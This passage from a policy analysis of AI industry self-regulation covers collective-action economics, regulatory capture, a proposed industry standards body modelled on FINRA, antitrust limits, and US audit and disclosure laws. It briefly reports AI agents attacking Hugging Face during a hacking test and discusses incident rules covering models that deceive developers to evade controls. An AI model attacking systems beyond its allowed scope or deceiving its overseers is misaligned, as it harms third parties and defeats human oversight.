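Suppose the cost, C, is $60 million and the total benefit to the industry, V, is $240 million. In an industry of three equal companies, each gains $80 million, so any of them would rather pay the whole cost than go without. In an industry of 12 equal companies, each gains $20 million, so none would pay the whole cost alone. All 12 would be better off if they split the cost equally, but each would prefer the others to pay it.

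Companies also have to keep an agreement after making it. Suppose n companies agree to test every model for a month before release, and they share the industry's profits equally while the agreement lasts. A company that skips the tests reaches the market first and takes all the profit for one period. The agreement then collapses, and competition wipes out everyone's profits. If a company values a dollar of next period's profit at d today, keeping the agreement pays when

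d ≥ 1 − 1/n

Three companies will keep cooperating only if a future dollar is worth at least 67 cents to them today. With ten companies, the threshold rises to 90 cents because each honest company's share is smaller, which makes cheating more tempting.

This is a textbook model of price cartels, and it fits AI safety only roughly. A developer that expects one decisive lead in AI may not care what its rivals do afterwards. The model also depends on companies noticing cheating at once, but rivals who try a public chatbot can't see which tests its developer skipped. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies test each other's models before release. Rivals would have the skill and motive to find faults, but they would also have a motive to copy what they saw, or to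 go easy on a competitor that would soon be testing them.

Companies in a small industry also share the blame for each other's accidents, as chemical companies did after Bhopal and nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents hacked the technology company Hugging Face. Two House members cited the attack when they announced a bill on controlling AI agents in general, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), so Anthropic and Google had good reason to care about OpenAI's controls.

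Even a small number of companies may not agree. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that AI companies had no consensus on standards. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The leading Chinese developers were not part of the talks. Three companies can organise themselves easily, but their rules would not cover competitors that might gain from ignoring them.

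### How the same companies can weaken the rules

Olson's arithmetic also applies when V is the money companies save through a weaker law. Suppose a weak audit law saves three developers $240 million a year and causes an extra $1 billion of expected harm, spread over 300 million people. Each developer gains $80 million, enough to fund extensive lobbying, while each member of the public loses about $3, so hardly anyone will take the time to read the bill.

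Companies can also gain from a strict law if it hurts their competitors more. Economists call using this tactic raising rivals' costs. A moderate audit, at AAL-2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, costs about $1 million or more. At $1 million, the audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year and 20% for one that earns $5 million. A large company might therefore support requiring the audit for every company, even if it didn't improve safety.

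Lawmakers can limit this damage by exempting small companies. Anthropic's framework for federal legislation would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A threshold like this protects start-ups, but it doesn't stop a large company from asking for rules that match what it already does, which would force its large rivals to change their practices.

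The regulator's lack of experts outside the companies may be a bigger problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely in an industry with fast innovation, concentrated resources and a large gap between what companies and regulators know. The AI industry has all three. In an industry of 50 firms, one might contradict another's claim that a test is impractical. If only three firms have trained the kind of model being tested and all three dislike the test, they will probably all tell the regulator it is impractical.

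A government can reduce this dependence by hiring its own experts. The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years and plans to help develop good practice that could later shape formal standards. It says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements. Officials can still ask its staff whether a test is feasible, since they have run similar tests and do not sell models.

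A government agency in charge of oversight could still be captured. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to a central AI regulator partly because the industry could capture it without any corruption. It adds that other groups whose work AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies and healthcare businesses, would also have reasons to influence the agency. The warning is fair, but private regulators face much the same pressures, often under less scrutiny.

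### What policy experts reported in 2024

Most arguments about capture in AI rely on theory or single examples. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024 to find out what people working in or near AI policy had seen. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers. The team approached nobody who was working at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

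| Method of influence | Interviews that named it (out of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as by promoting a company's own safety policy as the model for a law | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics, such as through research funding | 10 |
| Managing information, such as by withholding details of a model | 9 |
| Status, such as officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
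| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. One said developers were not yet pursuing this because their products were not yet commercially successful. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered beside the cost of training a model, which could reach a billion dollars. A $1 million audit would add 0.1% to that. These answers suggest that raising rivals' costs was a secondary worry in 2024, though the first interviewee's reason has weakened now that the leading developers have large businesses to protect.

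One interviewee called the appearance of industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to it. In an industry with only three companies, one meeting can produce that consensus. A former congressional staffer described the tactic of getting a company's existing practices written into law, so that it avoids new spending while its competitors have to catch up. Other interviewees said that large companies had more control over trade associations, which then presented those companies' views as the whole industry's.

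The study doesn't show that companies had captured American AI policy. Most interviewees thought they had not, although many worried about how much influence the industry had. Interviewees also disagreed about what the public interest was. They named 14 goals for regulation, and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview (15 of 17). The sample was small and not random, and the study excluded ways industry influence might help the public. The counts measure how often a subject came up with experts from outside the industry, not how much each method of influence changed policy.

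A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), gives a stronger warning, describing large AI companies' control of regulation as a significant threat to the rule of law.

In 2024, no interviewee thought companies were trying to capture AI policy through the design of regulatory institutions. Two years later, three of the largest developers were designing such an institution. Wei and colleagues had already warned that companies can capture private standards bodies as well as governments, because companies have more staff and money to devote to meetings.

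### From FINRA to a private standards body

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind and is now its chair, proposed an American standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026). The body would choose benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and update them as AI improved. A company whose model passed certain thresholds would count as a "Frontier Lab" and face pressure to follow good practice, such as publishing technical details, vetting key staff and securing its computer systems.

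These companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the review had proved reliable, they would have to pass it. Hassabis wanted the industry to provide most of the money, because skilled testers and large-scale tests are expensive. He wanted the government to oversee the body, and he wanted its staff to include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. If a review found a major risk, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). He told Axios that he hoped the body would start work before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

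He took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms. FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees and overseen by the federal markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules, and firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA can fine members or expel them, and expulsion usually ends a firm's business with the public.

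FINRA also has thousands of members, so it can discipline one with little risk to its budget. If three AI companies shared the cost of a standards body equally, any of them could cut the body's income by a third by leaving. That would make the body cautious about failing one of their models. A compulsory fee would fix this, but the government would have to set it by law.

By 21 July, *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported growing momentum for the idea. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a stronger regulator, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He favored a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with the power from its first day to block releases. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly considering an independent AI regulator that would answer to the SEC. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and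 the companies went ahead without it.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a late September report in The Information that the companies planned to start the body without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The name was tentative, and they were still discussing candidates for chief executive. The reports rely on unnamed sources, so details may change.

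| | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | The companies' plan, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | SEC | Yes | None |
| Who takes part | Firms that deal with the public generally have to | Volunteers at first; later every frontier developer | Volunteers |
| Main tasks | Rules, market surveillance, licences, disputes | Reviewing models before release | Standards for testing and incident reports; certifying outside auditors |
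| Power over a company that fails | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Companies would eventually have to pass the review | Not yet set out |

The September plan keeps FINRA's private self-regulation but drops its public oversight. The companies may not have wanted this, since they had first asked for federal oversight. Either way, the authority would have no regulator above it that could reject a weak rule or punish a company that left. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also began as an industry project, but it was backed by a federal regulator that could close a badly run plant.

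Certifying auditors could be the authority's most important task, because an auditor that needed the companies' approval to stay in business might hesitate to fail one of their models. All three companies have agreed under the White House Accord to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Even honest auditors would need some way to make companies act on what they find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also requires agreed measurements, a way to report failed checks to outsiders and a duty to fix the faults. The authority could supply the measurements fairly easily, because engineers from three companies can agree on a test, but forcing a founding member to delay a valuable product would be much harder.

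### The "cartel" charge and the call for binding law

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, wrote that AI needs guardrails, but that the "dispute is over who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. A smaller company has reason to worry that the standards could require computing power or staff that only the largest companies can afford. The founders could also set the benchmarks that determine which of their rivals count as frontier developers, and they might learn about a competitor's unreleased model during a review.

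Gomez's company, Cohere, also competes with the firms he accused. The essay *reverse regulatory capture* describes how industry interests use the accusation of capture to oppose regulation, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these claims. Cohere's later conduct makes Gomez's complaint about who gets to take part more credible, because the company was apparently willing to accept common standards in a wider group. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that in November 2026 Cohere signed a declaration with OpenAI, Anthropic and seven other companies that commits them to some independent testing and to common technical standards. Six governments also signed, but Google and Meta did not.

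The companies' public replies have been general. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it was better to work together on safety and cited airlines as a precedent, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry should coordinate to have enough time to develop AI safely. Neither reply covers how a small company would get a vote. Anthropic and Google did not respond to NDTV Profit's source for the story.

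According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, Senator Bernie Sanders instead wants "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry", because he thinks humanity's future is at stake. Giving Cohere a seat would not satisfy him, because any member could still leave. He and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, defined partly as AI that can match or exceed human abilities. The ban would leave a standards body much less to negotiate.

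OpenAI responds that it also supports binding law. Lehane named a bipartisan House bill that would require outside assessments of large developers and a Senate proposal on catastrophic risks, and summed up the company's position as "Whatever we can get through". But supporting a law does not commit a company to a strict one. If the standards authority opens before Congress acts, lawmakers may copy its rules or decide that it has made a law unnecessary.

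Companies find it easier to endorse a text that requires little of them. In December 2026, executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attended the launch of a set of AI principles at Buckingham Palace. These state that developers and the businesses using their models should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles are not meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

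### What competitors may agree on

Antitrust law is supposed to stop competitors from making agreements that harm customers. The main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing as illegal almost automatically. They usually judge technical standards by weighing their benefits against any harm to competition, so rivals can often agree on how to test a product.

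The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set a useful precedent for AI companies in their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains. They said companies could generally share technical information about attacks, such as the signs of an intrusion and ways to block it. The statement did not cover exchanges about prices, output, customers, costs or business strategy, and it does not settle whether AI companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

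| Agreement between AI developers | Likely position under American law |
|---|---|
| Sharing details of a new attack and how to stop it | Low risk if they leave out commercial information |
| Using the same safety tests or incident forms | Usually lawful if each company decides for itself what to release |
| Accepting only auditors that a joint body has certified | Depends partly on whether it shuts out competitors |
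| Delaying releases together or limiting the size of new models | Uncertain, with a serious risk of a lawsuit |
| Charging the same prices | Illegal |

An agreement among competitors can be unlawful even if it is meant to improve safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. AI developers that agreed to slow down together could face the same objection, even if the slowdown made an accident less likely.

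Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate on safety, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Lehane said in September that OpenAI saw no need for one. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. These positions may differ because the companies want legal protection for different things. Sharing the details of an attack needs much less protection than agreeing to delay a model.

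Officials have been sceptical. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that asking for regulation together with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already leaves room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Companies can also ask the department in advance whether it would object to a plan. This process would suit a standards body, because officials could judge whether its actual voting rules were fair to smaller companies.

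Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a limited exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. An unnamed source told reporters in September that Congress had added it to the annual defence bill. NDTV Profit describes the senators' bill as covering information sharing, so it would probably not protect an agreement to pause training, and it would do little for a standards body that wanted to set release dates.

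Antitrust law offers only limited protection against capture. Courts generally let competitors lobby the government together, even for a law that would harm their rivals, so three developers can jointly ask Congress for weak audits. Competitors have less freedom inside a private standards body. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's widely used electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the protection for lobbying did not cover this. If the new authority's founders similarly used its standards to shut out a competitor, that competitor could sue.

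Government oversight can protect companies legally as well as constrain them. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that stock exchange members could not face antitrust claims over their fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise those rates. A standards body under a federal regulator might get similar protection for an agreed delay, if Congress gave the regulator enough authority. By going ahead without the government, the three companies have probably made the slowdown Hassabis had in mind harder to arrange legally.

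## How have AI developers shaped audit and disclosure law in the United States?

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both told American lawmakers that they supported outside audits of AI developers. Illinois was the only state with a law requiring them, and its audit rule does not take effect until 2028. In California, the governor vetoed a bill with an audit requirement in 2024, and the legislature removed the requirement from a second bill in 2025 to satisfy opponents.

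When a company declares its support for a bill matters almost as much as the support itself. A developer that backs a strict bill while the vote is still open risks being bound by it. It risks much less by backing a bill that has lost its audit clause, or one that the governor is about to sign.

### California's two attempts

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and hire an outside auditor to check that they complied. Fines could have reached 10% of the value of the computing power used to train the model for a first offence and 30% for a repeat offence, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September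 analysis of the successor bill.

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Anthropic first asked for changes. After the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, accepted several of them, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill, including its audit requirement, that September. His main objection was that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Trade associations had also complained that the bill overlooked small developers, but that doesn't show they persuaded him.

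Newsom then set up a working group of academics and policy experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. The early July version required developers to publish their safety plans and say how they used outside assessors, but it did not require an audit. The Assembly committee proposed adding an audit requirement at its 16 July hearing. Its analysis for the hearing, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), explains that auditors would check every year whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol. The requirement would start only in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

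By 5 September the audit had gone from the text, along with several other requirements.

| | July 2025, with the committee's amendments | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Largest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| What a developer publishes about outside testers | Their results, the access they had, and any limits on their work or on what they could disclose | A summary of how far they were involved |
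| Assessments of risk from models used inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| When losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident | If it causes death, injury, or damage to money or property | If it causes death or injury |

The audit was the most conspicuous loss, but the change to the rules on outside testers had an earlier effect. Under the July text, anyone reading a developer's report could have told a month of thorough testing from a few days of it, and could have seen whether the testers were free to talk. The September text lets a developer leave most of this out. The legislature also removed contractors from the bill's protection for whistleblowers, so an outside tester or auditor who reports a problem to the state cannot rely on it. (One change made the bill stricter. The number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe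 fell from more than 100 to more than 50.)

The committee described the changes as a response to "opposition concerns" but did not say who had asked for which change. The registered opponents were business groups, including the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents software companies. That summer BSA also objected to audit requirements for private companies' AI systems in general, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). BSA said the field lacked agreed standards, rules of conduct for auditors and sufficient resources. Business groups therefore probably got the audit removed, but this evidence doesn't tie the removal to a particular developer.

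The cuts did not win over the California Chamber of Commerce or two technology associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). The groups thanked Wiener for the amendments but asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and for fewer special rules on whistleblowers. They also complained that the bill's main duties still did not apply to small developers, who could build dangerous models too. Covering small companies would have made the bill stricter, but it would also have created many more opponents.

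Anthropic supported the September version. In a letter to the committee, it praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts" and said the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. A former congressional staffer had described writing a company's existing practices into law to Wei and colleagues as a tactic against competitors. Anthropic also gave a more public-spirited reason, that without a law competition might push developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. By then the bill required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing, but Anthropic's support came before the final vote and may have helped the bill, which most of the industry's lobbyists still opposed.

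### What SB 53 has made public

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. So far, it has mainly produced public documents that companies write about themselves. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results. The law doesn't set a standard for either document. Each company chooses the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, though it must describe its approach to them.

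Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already published frameworks of this kind, so the main change is that a developer can now be fined for ignoring its own. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to face the main duties. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company that no longer wants to keep a commitment may prefer to revise it rather than break it.

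The state receives more information than the public does. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state's public records law does not cover these reports. The office's first public summary of incidents is due in January 2027, and it will combine the reports without identifying the developers. Almost a year after the law took effect, the public therefore had no official figures to compare with the companies' own accounts.

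The 2025 amendments also narrowed what companies must report. The final text counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Nobody died or was hurt, and OpenAI could probably have argued that the attack met neither definition. That argument would have been harder to make under the July 2025 wording, which included financial and property damage.

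### New York's disclosure law and Illinois's audit

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) in June 2025. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. The amended act does not require independent compliance audits, according to the law firm Cooley, which compared it with the laws of California and Illinois. The California committee's comparison of SB 53 with the version that New York legislators passed doesn't mention an audit either. The first versions of the bill did require an outside audit, which is probably why some summaries still list one.

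Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act mostly copies the other two states' disclosure rules and defines a frontier model the same way, as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets the thresholds.

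According to Cooley, the auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls, identify material departures from the requirements and recommend improvements where appropriate. Auditors must have relevant expertise, follow generally accepted auditing standards and avoid specified conflicts of interest. The developer must send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 30 days of receiving it. The public gets a redacted version and a summary of the findings.

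Such an audit could catch a company that promised to test whether a model could help with biological weapons and then skipped the test. It would be less useful against a company that promised very little, because the law requires each developer to have a framework and follow it but lets the developer decide how much risk the framework allows. The audits of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, had the same weakness, but the Illinois audit has the advantage that it is required by law and officials see the report.

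The law firm Cooley is already advising developers on how to prepare for audits. It warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between a company's policies and its practices, though exposing those gaps is largely the purpose of an audit. It also recommends reviewing the role of legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and their clients confidential. This is ordinary legal advice, but if a company sends its internal safety reviews through its lawyers, the auditor may see fewer of them.

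OpenAI and Anthropic both backed Illinois's SB 315, arguing that more capable systems needed new standards, according to MLex (2026). Unlike SB 53, the bill still required an audit when it became law, so their support is better evidence that they can accept one. It may not have been a large concession, because the audit mainly tests whether companies follow their own rules, and Congress has about a year and a half to replace it before it starts. Two members of Congress introduced a bill to replace it in the same month that Illinois enacted SB 315.

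### Auditors that nobody has to hire

California returned to the subject in 2026 with two laws that regulate auditors but don't require anyone to be audited. The original version of the first, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, would have let private bodies certify AI models and applications in return for protection from lawsuits. Each certifier would have written its own plan for judging developers, which the state attorney general could approve or reject but not change. The attorney general would have had to appoint at least one certifier. The bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and told legislators that only a handful of groups were likely to qualify.

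The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called the protection "near total immunity" and gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the victim's family could not have won damages from the developer or the fleet's owner under the original bill unless it could prove intentional misconduct. The committee also worried that certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients.

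McNerney weakened the legal protection for developers of certified products in April 2025, and the final law weakened it again. Under the April amendments, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken proper care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Under the law Newsom signed, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the court weighs it alongside other evidence. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company met good safety standards, so the final wording may add little to existing law.

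The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed the original bill, as did consumer groups. The Chamber said that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague and that the attorney general's office lacked technical expertise. Both associations also objected that industry would have too small a role in the certifying bodies. They apparently did not think the bill's protection from lawsuits was worth letting someone else write the standards. A group of academics and other experts supported the bill because they thought independent specialists could update standards faster than a government agency.

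The second law, AB 1405, came from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also chaired the committee that proposed SB 53's audit. It was meant to prepare for audits that other laws might later require. In July 2025 the Chamber, BSA, CCIA, TechNet and another technology association opposed it. BSA wanted legislators to instead consider impact assessments, which a company can carry out itself. A coalition that included TechNet argued that the bill's protections for auditors' employees duplicated existing whistleblower laws.

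The two laws create two levels of recognition for auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with California law must register with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to Mondaq. Registered auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or have interests that could reasonably be expected to bias them. They must report the audit's scope, results and limitations, whether the company followed its own safety standards, and how to fix any deficiencies. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

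A registered auditor can then apply for the higher status of an independent verification organization (IVO), which requires proven expertise in assessing AI risks. IVOs must report every year on their methods, governance and relevant funding. SB 813 also directs the agency to let companies reuse earlier audits that met similar requirements. This saves money but could allow audits done to a looser standard to count toward a stricter one, so the law requires a check for gaps first.

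OpenAI and Anthropic backed both bills, unlike the associations that usually lobby for technology companies. BSA, one such association, still objected in September 2026 that California should build on national and international standards rather than create its own. The two developers had less reason to object because neither law would make them hire an auditor, and if they hired one anyway, as both soon agreed to do under the White House Accord, the audit might help them in court. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, published a supportive statement on 9 September, the day Newsom signed the bills, when it could no longer affect the text. He wrote that OpenAI would "prefer independent technical assessments to be required at the federal level" but that California could help set the rules in the meantime.

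On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and to open the auditor registry that year, well before registration becomes compulsory. He asked for recommendations by 16 November on whether IVOs should work on site at frontier developers and check the reports that SB 53 requires. The agency was also to consider a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models and wider incident reporting that would cover loss of control. Several of these proposals had appeared in the bill he vetoed in 2024 or in parts of SB 53 that legislators removed. A series of incidents with AI agents seems to have done more to revive these ideas than any company's change of position.

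### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) could replace these state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It divides developers into three tiers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | None, but it must publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents |
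| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over the past three years | A yearly audit of whether it complied with the law |
| Very large | Has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over the past three years | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by an IVO |

Under the revenue test, a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, no matter how much it spent on training.

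For the largest developers, the IVO's assessment would go well beyond the Illinois audit, covering whether a company's safeguards are good enough and not only whether the company followed them. The IVO could see unredacted records at any time. Of the American audit proposals here, this one most clearly ties an auditor's finding to a consequence. If the IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development or use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time under a final order.

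The standard itself is less clear. The bill would treat safeguards as acceptable if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model could be allowed to pose more danger. An IVO would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of an engineered pandemic, and two competent auditors could easily disagree. The developer would also supply much of the evidence about the benefits. A new Commerce Department office would set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks, which might reduce this problem if they were strict enough.

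OpenAI endorsed part of the bill in September, when Lehane met lawmakers in Washington and supported its requirement that an independent organisation judge whether a developer's protocols are rigorous enough. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessments. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not endorsed the bill as a whole. Lehane's support is probably the strongest evidence in any of these cases that a developer is willing to accept audits, because the clause is demanding, the bill was still in committee, and OpenAI would almost certainly belong to the highest tier. But partial support leaves a company free to oppose the final bill over something else.

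### What the companies would get in return

Under the federal bill, companies would accept national audits and disclosure rules, and in exchange Congress would bar the states from adding their own, which is called preemption. An earlier attempt at preemption, which offered supporters of state regulation nothing in return, failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

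In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a more balanced deal in a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have needed a government-licensed IVO to check both their compliance and the adequacy of their safeguards. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists BSA among the draft's supporters. A year earlier, BSA had told California that the auditing industry was too immature for compulsory audits of private companies. BSA may have supported the 269-page draft for other reasons, since it also covered research, cybersecurity and jobs. But BSA's support suggests that some companies object less to audits when the same law limits state regulation.

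The union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen criticised the preemption clause. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states warned that the technology industry would use the clause to attack state laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The lawmakers included Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own disclosure bill had died in the state senate that year after the White House called it "unfixable".

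The July bill narrowed both the preemption of state law and the audit requirements. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. States could still make general laws, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. The bill also reserved the IVO's assessment for the very largest developers. A company with $2 billion in annual revenue and $3 billion in total AI spending would have needed that assessment under the June draft, but would need only the yearly compliance audit under the July bill.

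In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, AVERI, the auditing institute founded by Miles Brundage, welcomed the narrower preemption and the audit provisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Audits depend partly on what employees tell the auditor, so the second objection concerns the quality of the audits as well as fairness to staff.

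On 19 November Trahan released an outline that changed the deal much more. It made the federal rules a minimum, so they would override only state laws less protective than the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text had not yet appeared. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

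A federal floor would require someone to decide which state laws are more protective. A company that has trained a frontier model, has $600 million in annual revenue and has spent $500 million on AI over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the thresholds of the July federal bill. If another frontier developer had $100 million in annual revenue and had spent $2 billion on AI over the same period, the federal bill would cover it and Illinois would not. Neither law is stricter in every respect. Congress could compare each requirement separately, which would preserve more state rules but leave companies with the patchwork they complain about.

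The November version gives the industry less reason to support the bill. Under the July version, developers would have had a single set of audit and disclosure rules. The November version sets only a floor, so they would face the federal rules and any stricter state ones. As in the agenda-setter model, the default outcome also matters, because without a federal law developers still face the Illinois audit in 2028, and possibly others. They therefore still have a reason to want preemption, but less reason to accept new federal duties without it.

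### How far the developers agree

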